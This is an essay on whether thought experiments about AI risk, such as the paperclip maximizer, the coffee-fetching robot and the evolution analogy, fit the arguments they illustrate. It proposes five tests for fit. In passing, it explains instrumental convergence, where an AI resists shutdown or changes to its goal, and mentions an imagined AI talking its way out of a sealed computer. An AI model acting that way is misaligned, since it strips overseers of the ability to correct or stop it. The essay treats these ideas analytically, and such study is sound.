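# Do AI risk thought experiments match the arguments they stand for?

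## What thought experiments do in arguments about AI risk

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone works through to reach a conclusion about something else. Galileo imagined dropping weights, and the young Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light. Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on thought experiments, partly because much of their worry is about machines that nobody has built yet.

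In the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, somebody gives an extremely capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. People use this story to make different points. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used paperclip-making only as an example of a goal no human would have, along with counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever, to show that a mind with such a goal is conceivable. Others tell the story as a lesson about careless instructions, a rough picture of what will probably happen, or a reason to stop building such machines. A listener who agrees with the story may have accepted any of these points.

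Three terms help distinguish these uses. The scenario is the invented or borrowed case, here the machine and its paperclips. The target argument is the argument about real AI systems that the scenario illustrates or supports, written out as premises and a conclusion. Structural fidelity is how far the target argument depends on the same features and causal relations that produce the result in the scenario. It has little to do with realism. A cartoonish story can have high fidelity, while a story with convincing detail about server rooms and office politics has low fidelity if a stolen password causes its disaster and the target argument concerns systems that nobody has sabotaged.

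### Four jobs for a scenario

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) endorses the old advice to judge each thought experiment on its specific purpose. El Skaf and Stuart's *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* lists about ten purposes, from exposing a contradiction in a theory to showing that an idea deserves more work. In arguments about AI risk, the four that matter most are showing that something is possible, explaining a mechanism, suggesting that something is likely, and guiding a choice.

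Possibility is the easiest claim to establish, since one coherent case is enough. The paperclip story establishes a possibility if it shows that a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, describes the thought experimenter as answering a series of "what if" questions and trying to fit the answers into one consistent model. The situation is possible if the answers fit together and impossible if they keep contradicting each other. A consistent model shows that the situation could physically happen, but only if it keeps the actual laws of physics. If it suspends some of them, it shows only that the idea contains no contradiction.

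Some scenarios explain a mechanism by showing how one thing leads to another. A robot ordered to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, so even this simple task gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Newton's drawing of a cannon on a mountaintop worked in the same way. If the cannon fires the ball fast enough, the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls, so the ball circles the Earth as the Moon does. Calculation would have given the same conclusion, as the Stanford entry notes, so the drawing added understanding but no new evidence.

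It is harder to use a thought experiment to show that an outcome is likely, because a single case, real or invented, does not show how often something happens. For example, people often argue that an AI will probably end up with goals its training did not aim at, because natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants and humans then invented contraception. That is only one case. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, recommend thought experiments to researchers who study how people use computers, and sharply distinguish them from techniques for imagining futures. People choose a scenario for a thought experiment because it captures the relevant features, even if it is improbable as a future. To get a probability from it, they need something else, such as a count of similar cases or a theory of how often the mechanism operates.

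Other thought experiments are used to argue about what people should do. In one, the engineers of a plane give it a one-in-ten chance of crashing. If you would refuse to board, the argument goes, then nobody should build an AI whose makers give similar odds of catastrophe. The model for this kind of reasoning is the philosopher Judith Thomson's violinist. You wake to find that strangers have connected your body to an unconscious musician, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson concluded that a right to life does not include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, which undercuts a common argument against abortion. Opponents can agree that you may disconnect yourself and still deny that pregnancy is similar. Likewise, someone who would refuse the plane can deny that building AI is similar, because that choice also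 depends on the benefits, the alternatives and who bears the risk.

### How imagining could teach anybody anything

Philosophers have argued for decades about how thought experiments like these can yield knowledge when nobody has measured anything. Each of their answers implies a different way to check a scenario.

Galileo's falling weights are a favourite test case for thought experiments. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If a light musket ball (L) is tied to a heavy cannonball (H), the slower musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone (H + L < H). But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster (H + L > H). These predictions contradict each other, so Aristotle's rule fails, and Galileo's conclusion that all bodies fall at the same speed seems to follow without further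 argument.

The philosopher of science John Norton (2004) contends in *On Thought Experiments* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. A good one has a structure that guarantees the result, plus details that can be changed without affecting it. Newton drew conclusions about space from a spinning bucket of water, and a leather bucket would have worked as well as a wooden one. Bostrom's sand grains could likewise stand in for the paperclips. On this view, when a thought experiment goes wrong, the cause is a false premise or a bad inference, and the way to find it is to write the argument out.

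Thought experiments do go wrong, even vivid ones. Norton gives the example of a helicopter rotor in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*. The rotor's lift is mv, where m is the mass of air it moves each second and v is the speed of that air. Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps, and halving its rotation rate halves the air's speed. The rotor now moves 2m of air per second at speed v/2, so the lift is still mv. Repeating these changes forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still yet produces the same lift. But a small rotor at rest produces no lift, and doubling its size forever never gives it any. The two versions are equally easy to picture, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an infinitely large rotor at rest produces lift.

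The main complaint against Norton is that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument does not prove it was an argument all along. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, compares this to judging which of two people is bigger. We do this by looking at them. Someone could reach the same verdict every time by counting their molecules, but that would not show that the rest of us count molecules. Cooper adds that some imaginings, such as picturing a shade of blue one has never seen, do not break down into premises. Both points count against Norton's account of what goes on in people's heads. They do much less to weaken Norton's other claim, that a thought experiment justifies its conclusion only as far as the reconstructed argument does. That second claim is the one that matters for AI scenarios, which are mostly about goals, actions and consequences, and these are fairly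 easy to put into sentences.

Brown thinks the best thought experiments do something no argument can. Galileo got from Aristotle's theory to a better one without any new data. The result was not a truth of logic either, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Galileo's contradiction would not arise in that case, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. Brown concludes that the mind can sometimes perceive a law of nature directly, as some philosophers believe mathematicians perceive numbers, though it can also misperceive. Cooper explains the result more simply. Galileo had already assumed that colour, shape and material make no difference, so equal speed was the only option left once the contradiction had ruled out the others.

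The deeper problem is that nobody knows how to tell a clear intellectual perception from a clouded one. Norton illustrates this with a rod cut from a metal plate and sent at an angle towards the slot it came from. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of travel. An observer on the plate sees a shortened rod pass through the slot, while an observer on the rod apparently sees a shortened slot that is too small. The contradiction seems to refute the shrinking and establish that length never changes with motion, just as Galileo's thought experiment refuted one theory and established another. But the argument rests on a hidden and false assumption that the rod and slot stay parallel from both points of view. People found the mistake by looking for a false premise, and picturing the scene more carefully would not have revealed it. The same caution applies to the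 feeling of recognition that a good AI story produces.

Daniel Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps", stories that draw out a gut reaction. He likes good ones but thinks many rely on prejudice and crude everyday concepts. In one by Frank Jackson, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. She sees a red tomato and learns something new, which suggests that some facts are not physical. Dennett changes the tomato to a bright blue banana. Mary immediately protests that this is a trick, because her physical knowledge already tells her what yellow looks like. With this change to the story, she seems to have learned nothing.

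This is an excellent warning, but as a general theory it leaves out the work people do after their first reaction. Sartori (2023), in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, objects that we use thought experiments to test whether our intuitions are true, as well as to bring them out. Crude concepts can also lead to lasting results. Galileo imagined tossing a ball and watching birds fly in a ship's cabin, and saw that nothing there would reveal whether the ship was in port or gliding over a calm sea. He used only everyday thinking, and the principle behind his example survives in Einstein's physics.

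Nancy Nersessian's account comes closest to the idea of structural fidelity. On her view, the reader uses the story to build a mental model of the situation and then simulates what happens. The result carries over to the world because the model shares the spatial, temporal and causal structure of the real situation. Sartori replies that any two systems share some structure, much of it irrelevant or misleading, and that the whole difficulty is finding the structure that matters. Writing out the target argument in full helps because its premises specify which features have to match, but it cannot show that real systems have those features.

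### Valid inside the story, valid outside it

Sartori proposes borrowing a distinction from laboratory science. A thought experiment has internal validity if its result follows from the scenario as described. It has external validity if the result also holds in the real case the scenario represents.

Another of Galileo's thought experiments shows the gap between a result in a story and a result about the world. A ball rolls down one side of a V-shaped groove, with no friction or air, and climbs the other side to the height it started from. If the far side is less steep, the ball travels further to reach that height. If the far side is flat, the ball can never reach it, so it rolls forever. The reasoning is sound within the story, but no real ball has ever behaved this way. To apply the result to the world, the reader has to translate it into the claim that a body would keep moving if no force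 acted on it, and that things come close to doing so where forces are weak, as in interstellar space. The justification for this translation lies largely outside the story, in experience with pendulums and in knowing that the idealisations are harmless here.

Real experiments have the same weakness. The drug benoxaprofen did well in several trials with patients of all ages. But most of the people who later took it were old, and its side effects in old people were serious.

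Arguments over AI scenarios are mostly about external validity, or whether a scenario's assumptions would hold in the real world, because whoever writes a scenario can set its facts. If a machine wants only paperclips, far outclasses humanity and can't be stopped, disaster follows almost by definition. Few critics dispute that. They doubt that anyone will build a machine with one fixed goal, or that it would gain such a lead before people noticed, and a more vivid story doesn't address those doubts.

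There are exceptions. Cooper points out that a thought experiment can fail when nobody can answer its "what if" questions. Her example is a philosopher's story about people who split like amoebas, which leaves unclear how their bodies would divide. A story about a mind far cleverer than the story's author can have a similar problem. When an imagined AI talks its way out of a sealed computer, readers can fairly ask whether any words would have worked, which is a question about what happens inside the story.

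### The AI ideas that the scenarios rely on

Judging external validity requires some knowledge of the real system. In current debates that is usually a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical operations, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

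The network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its numerical settings to reduce its measured error. Each step replaces the settings θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. People choose what counts as error, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line.

A system's goal can go wrong in two ways. Outer misalignment means that people gave the system the wrong goal, as when a company rewards a program for holding users' attention and the program learns to show them posts that make them angry. Inner misalignment means that the system learned a different goal from the one it was trained on. If the exit was in the top right corner of every practice maze, a program trained to reach the exit may have learned to head for that corner instead.

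The other two ideas come from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A footnote limits the claim to logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine some particular goal would be easy in practice.

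Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals are likely to seek similar means, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still protect itself, because it can do more for its goal if it is around to pursue it. It may resist changes to that goal for the same reason. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals if that were the only way to convince others that it would keep a bargain.

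## How a badly matched scenario misleads people

A reader can understand all of these ideas and still believe an AI story for reasons unrelated to them. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how a story, a metaphor or a choice of words can change people's judgments without giving them a good reason to. Few of their experiments mention AI, and some of the famous results are less reliable than others.

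### Added detail

Adding a condition to an event can't make it more probable. For any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens whenever A and B both happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that most people break this rule without noticing. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Then they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. The second can't be more probable, yet 85% chose it. The students apparently judged how well each answer fitted Linda, who sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller.

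Statistical training reduced the error but didn't remove it. On a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Researchers found the effect again in a later, preregistered Linda experiment on 1,032 people. A similar sketch of a man named James didn't produce it, so the effect seems to depend partly on the character.

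Forecasts are closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break plus an invasion. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

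The invasion seems to have raised the estimates because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how probable an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the two together. They tested the role of causes with a question about a man in a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was someone else, so his age couldn't explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%. An AI story that gives the machine a motive may seem more believable for the same reason.

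The forecasters' answers can be read more kindly. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded some of them of a route to the crisis that the others had overlooked. That is a legitimate use of a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to show that an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main way of estimating its probability.

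They also warn that scenarios make a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Scenarios can therefore make people too calm as well as too worried. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 33% chance of coming true in full, though no single step sounds doubtful. But if something could go wrong in twenty independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 46%. Someone who hears all twenty scenarios and finds each far-fetched may wrongly conclude there is little to worry about.

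### Fiction as evidence

People who argue that AI is dangerous noticed this problem early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first and best-known of them, retold the Istanbul experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. He had coined "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's page on the term. He made the full case against it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

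Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as historical cases rather than prophecies, as if machines had already started a nuclear war on another planet and the question was whether it would happen here too. But a scriptwriter has to choose one sequence of events and fill in its details, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Someone who asks whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the harder job of working out which of countless possible futures are worth asking about.

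Films also distort the danger. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct without warning, because heroes who fight off an invasion are more fun to watch. Someone who pictures AI risk as an army of marching robots may therefore feel safer than they should. The warning also applies to the scenarios Yudkowsky's own side uses. Nobody has observed a paperclip maximizer either, and the writer Matthew Barnett has since objected to AI risk advocates' reliance on analogies.

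### Metaphors for crime

A metaphor can influence which remedy people prefer. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real wild beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for instance by teaching people better hygiene. Other participants then read about rising crime in an invented city, in a text that called crime either a beast or a virus. Most people in both groups wanted tougher law enforcement, but the majority was larger in the beast group. A second experiment found a difference between the groups even when only one word in the text changed.

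In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two psychologists found the effect even when people could compare a list of policies and pick the best. Very few participants thought the metaphor had been important to their decision.

Other researchers have had less success finding an effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen and colleagues added a version of the Addison text with no metaphor. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people saw, and the choice of metaphor made no difference. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran two more experiments and did find an effect, but they also found that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. They stressed that such studies need current opinion data and carefully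 controlled wording. The metaphor probably has some effect, but it can't be very large if studies can miss it this easily.

### Metaphors for AI

Lawyers and officials can choose from many metaphors for AI. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 2023 report for LawAI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons, along with the policy concerns that each emphasizes. In lawsuits over image generators, for example, the plaintiffs called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Their opponents compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which sounds much less like copying.

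One of Maas's examples is a clear case of low structural fidelity. Computer security researchers often publish the flaws they find, because this helps defenders fix them. Some people have argued by analogy that AI developers should publish models that criminals could misuse. But a model may exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's willingness to believe a convincing fake, and these are much harder to patch than software, so the analogy leaves out what made openness safe in computer security. It is hard to tell from examples like this how much the metaphor affected anyone's decision, because people also choose metaphors to suit policies they already want.

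Members of the public have their own comparisons for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common answers were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34%, as "teacher" and "friend" became more common relative to "computer" and "search engine".

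People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, along with scores for how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised that to 21%. Cheng and colleagues point out that their data can't show causation. Someone who already trusts a chatbot will naturally choose "friend" over "thief". The participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers.

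In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 815 Americans to test whether humanlike wording changes people's views of AI. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read texts, paired in the same way, about recommendation systems such as those that suggest films. Before and after the reading, participants answered questions about AI, including loss of human control and whether AI would replace workers. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to almost all of the answers.

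A fifth group of 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but that result is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on loss of human control, the subject closest to most AI scenarios.

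Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style. That is mildly reassuring, since an article's reasons are part of its content. But the alarming articles contained frightening images as well as arguments and facts, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these changed people's minds.

Critics also worry that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which such stories made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiment tested individual readers, so it can't rule out that the stories lead governments and funders to neglect those harms.

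### Order and wording

Philosophers seem to be subject to these effects too, even though they work with thought experiments professionally. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed, although the order has no bearing on whether a principle is true.

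In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tested hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group from other fields. Some questions concerned a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Others used a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 lives. People usually prefer a treatment that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone, but many switch to the gamble when the same treatment is described as one under which 400 people will die.

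Order and wording influenced the philosophers as much as the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case didn't help. In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a different research team describes a later study of moral philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers still gave different answers depending on whether the wording stressed gains or losses. By a lenient statistical standard, laypeople showed a bias in four of the five scenarios and philosophers in three. An effect reported in earlier research, that people judge their own actions differently from someone else's, probably doesn't exist in either group.

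These results matter most for scenarios about what to do. A plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing also has a nine-in-ten chance of arriving safely, so anyone who relies on people refusing to board should check that they refuse under both descriptions.

### Persuasive stories that are also accurate

Most of this evidence is about bank tellers, crime and trolleys, and people may react differently to AI scenarios. The experiments also mostly measured opinions soon after people read a short text, whereas someone interested in AI may hear the paperclip story dozens of times over several years, often along with objections. Repetition could make the story more or less persuasive.

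Stories can also help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people what could go wrong with medical AI and sorted the answers into 17 kinds of harm. Without a story, most answers fell into three categories: worse health, loss of a service and breaches of privacy. People who read a story gave more varied answers, and people who also discussed it gave the most varied, including political and cultural harms that nobody else mentioned. A standard measure of variety, which has a maximum of about 4.1 for 17 categories, was 2.3 with no story, 2.9 with a story and 3.7 with a story and a discussion. A wider range of answers isn't necessarily more accurate, but it gives people more possible harms to assess.

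A story's power to sway people does not count against it either. Newton's cannon is vivid and memorable, and the Moon does stay in orbit for the reason it illustrates. Being gripping is no better a reason to reject the paperclip story than to accept it.

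## Five tests for whether a scenario fits its argument

Five tests make it easier to compare a scenario with its target argument and judge whether the scenario supports it. Nobody has proposed them as a set. They come from philosophers, psychologists and people who argue about AI risk, some of whom disagree about how dangerous AI is.

1. Strength: do people cite the scenario only for as strong a claim as it can support? This follows from the old advice to judge a thought experiment on its purpose, which Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, applied to AI.
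2. Coverage: does the scenario represent every premise of the target argument, without simply assuming the disputed one? Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, worked out a version of this test for mathematical models.
3. Mechanism: does whatever produces the outcome in the scenario also operate in the real case? This comes from theories of analogy by Mary Hesse, Dedre Gentner and Paul Bartha.
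4. Substitution: does the verdict survive when an equally apt alternative replaces an arbitrary detail, or the whole comparison? Daniel Dennett recommends changing the details, and Barnett tries changing the comparison.
5. Evidence: is there now direct evidence about real AI systems that should outweigh the scenario? This is the main complaint of a 2026 essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*.

A scenario that fails a test gives its target argument little support, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

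### Strength

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they might have life too. John Stuart Mill later rejected Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets. The logician Susan Stebbing was less critical of it because his conclusion was so modest.

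The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's case to show that a weak conclusion is easier to support than a strong one. It also distinguishes two meanings of "plausible", which can describe a claim that has some degree of probability or one that only deserves investigation. Charles Darwin claimed only that the comparison with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was reason enough to check whether it explained the facts.

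People who make comparisons about AI are often less careful. Barnett's January 2024 post lists ten such comparisons, including Geoffrey Hinton's with nuclear weapons and the interviewer Rob Wiblin's with octopuses that don't exist yet. Barnett thinks a comparison can explain a new concept, give someone a picture, or supply one example from a class of similar cases so that people can work out how often something happens. A comparison may explain a concept very well and still be a poor argument. One meant to show how often something happens is weak until somebody has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that give the opposite impression.

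To apply the test, a reader needs to know the scenario's purpose. This can be hard to identify, because a speaker may use a story to suggest that disaster is likely and then, when challenged, defend only the claim that it is possible.

### Coverage

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a dispute about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, and gives this argument:

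1. The rocket is pointing directly at the Moon.
2. The Moon will move away from where it is now.
3. The rocket is too slow to get there before that happens.

Alice and Bob may not know enough physics to predict exactly what the rocket will do. They may even live in a world where nobody has invented calculus. Checking Bob's argument is easier and requires a model that includes whatever each premise is about. Premise 1 requires a direction for the rocket and a direction for the Moon, premise 2 requires a Moon that moves, and premise 3 requires a way to work out how long the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to check the argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

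A very inaccurate model may be good enough. Suppose nothing has gravity, the rocket flies at speed v straight toward the Moon's starting point, a distance d away, and the Moon moves sideways at speed u. The flight takes d/v, in which time the Moon moves ud/v. This model includes everything in Bob's three premises, but it doesn't settle whether the rocket misses, because that also depends on the Moon's size. If the Moon has radius r, the rocket misses when ud/v > r. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, moves at about 1 km per second and has a radius of about 1,740 km, so the rocket would have to travel at more than 220 km per second to hit it. At 11 km per second, roughly the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, the flight lasts nearly ten hours and the Moon moves about twenty times its own radius.

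So Bob's argument looks good, even though the model is wrong about almost everything else in the solar system. Listing what each premise requires lets people reject bad models quickly, but the missing radius shows that a model that passes this check may still lack something important.

A scenario can fail this test by leaving out a disputed premise or by assuming it. Kovarik and colleagues apply their method to an argument that an extremely powerful AI with a badly specified goal would wipe out humanity. One of its premises is that people can't define what they care about precisely enough to put it into a machine's goal. They therefore reject any model in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm", since whoever wrote the labels has already solved that problem. A story about a machine that misunderstands every instruction makes the opposite mistake. It can't show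 that real machines would misunderstand their instructions, because it assumes the misunderstanding from the start.

They add two conditions that apply to any argument. The first is that somebody must have built or chosen the model mainly because it represents the real case reasonably well. The rules of chess meet this condition for someone studying the game, but not for someone using chess as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms. An honest attempt at accuracy is enough, but a model that uses a made-up speed for the Moon fails. A writer who invents a story because it is memorable, and later presents it as a forecast, hasn't met the condition either.

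The other general condition is that people can solve the model, meaning that an excellent team of experts could find a nearly optimal way to pursue each goal within it and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for simple puzzles and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world or a detailed simulation of it. This condition matters less, because people can still run experiments in a model they can't solve. For a story told in words, the closest equivalent is internal validity, since readers must at least be able to tell what would happen next.

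### Mechanism

A scenario may represent every premise and still reach its ending for a reason that doesn't apply to real systems. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested writing out a comparison in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the unfamiliar. Each row contains a similarity, such as that the Earth has a moon and Mars has moons, and each column shows how the facts about one case depend on each other. Hesse required this dependence to be causal, so that the shared features help cause the feature we want to infer. Much of Reid's list does badly by this standard. Having a moon, for example, has no obvious bearing on whether a planet has life.

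Hesse's requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but the long list of matches was enough reason to test his guess.

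The psychologist Dedre Gentner also holds that relations matter more than appearances. Gentner and Smith (2012) point out that a dishwasher may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. Water in a pipe looks nothing like current in a wire, yet the same equation describes both. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. In Gentner's theory, the best comparisons match a whole system of connected relations, a property she calls systematicity.

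Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that people in early experiments tended to recall earlier cases with similar surface features, not similar relations, though researchers later disputed the finding. If it is right, it may help explain why talk of dangerous AI reminds so many people of robots in films.

Matching relations can mislead people too. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Someone who prefers the closest match, without asking whether each shared feature helps or hinders life, will wrongly conclude that the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars today.

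Bartha's 2010 theory avoids this problem by starting with the familiar case, which must have a clear link between the features both cases share and the further feature to be inferred. The link is often causal, but it doesn't have to be. There must also be no known difference that would break the link in the unfamiliar case.

One of the examples, from mathematics, starts with the fact that of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. It is better to judge this guess by looking at why the rectangle result is true, since counting the similarities between rectangles and boxes would not help. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so a rectangle with a fixed perimeter has the largest area when its sides are equal. For a box with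 sides a, b and c, a fixed surface area fixes the sum of ab, bc and ca, and the product of those three numbers is (abc)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the same reasoning applies to boxes and the guess is correct.

The equivalent for an AI scenario is to find what causes the outcome and then look for that cause in real systems. For example, a film might show a robot that refuses to be switched off because it resents its owners. The film doesn't fit the argument about the coffee-fetching robot, even though both robots resist, because the coffee-fetching robot does so only to finish its task.

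### Substitution

Changing a story can help show what produces a reaction to it. Dennett, borrowing advice from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, suggests treating a thought experiment as a machine with many settings and trying to "turn all the knobs". *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, explains this through John Searle's Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely because it runs a program.

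Hofstadter and Dennett identified at least five features of the Chinese room that can be varied, including the system's size, its speed and the kind of being inside the room. Dennett later varied another by describing the whole system instead of the person in it. A program that could really hold a conversation in Chinese would be enormously complicated, and once readers think about everything it would have to do, it is no longer obvious that the system understands nothing.

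Even a small change of wording can cause a dispute over a thought experiment. Searle wrote of "bits of paper", and Hofstadter complained that this made readers underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude. But Hofstadter once misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that this completely misrepresented the argument. Dennett replied that if such a small change could determine whether a thought experiment works, its readers ought to know.

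Sometimes, though, the verdict should change. If Alice makes her rocket a hundred times faster, it will hit the Moon, and the verdict should change because speed is part of Bob's argument, whereas painting the rocket red should make no difference. Readers therefore need the written-out target argument to tell which details are arbitrary.

Barnett applies the same test to whole comparisons. He thinks people often choose a comparison for the image it evokes, without considering others that are just as natural. If an equally good comparison supports the opposite conclusion, the original provides little support until somebody explains why it is better. In a comment on Barnett's post, Chris Leong suggests that writers who use a comparison should also give a plausible alternative and explain why theirs is better, or where between the two they think AI lies.

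### Evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing how many the next war will have. Looking only at modern wars, or allowing for a large conflict that seems to be on its way, could improve the guess. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million casualties. There is direct evidence about that war, and even rough estimates of its casualties are far more useful than a fact about wars in general.

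The essay argues that much the same has happened with AI. In 2005 it may have been sensible to rely partly on broad comparisons, such as the one with human evolution, when guessing whether AI systems would do what people wanted. Researchers can now train a system in a particular way and see how it behaves in situations unlike its training. The essay accepts that the comparison with evolution still shows that a mismatch between goals and training is possible, but objects to using it to show anything stronger.

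The history of painkillers has a similar example. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Tests on animals and then on people showed that it did, so the curved tails were no longer needed as evidence.

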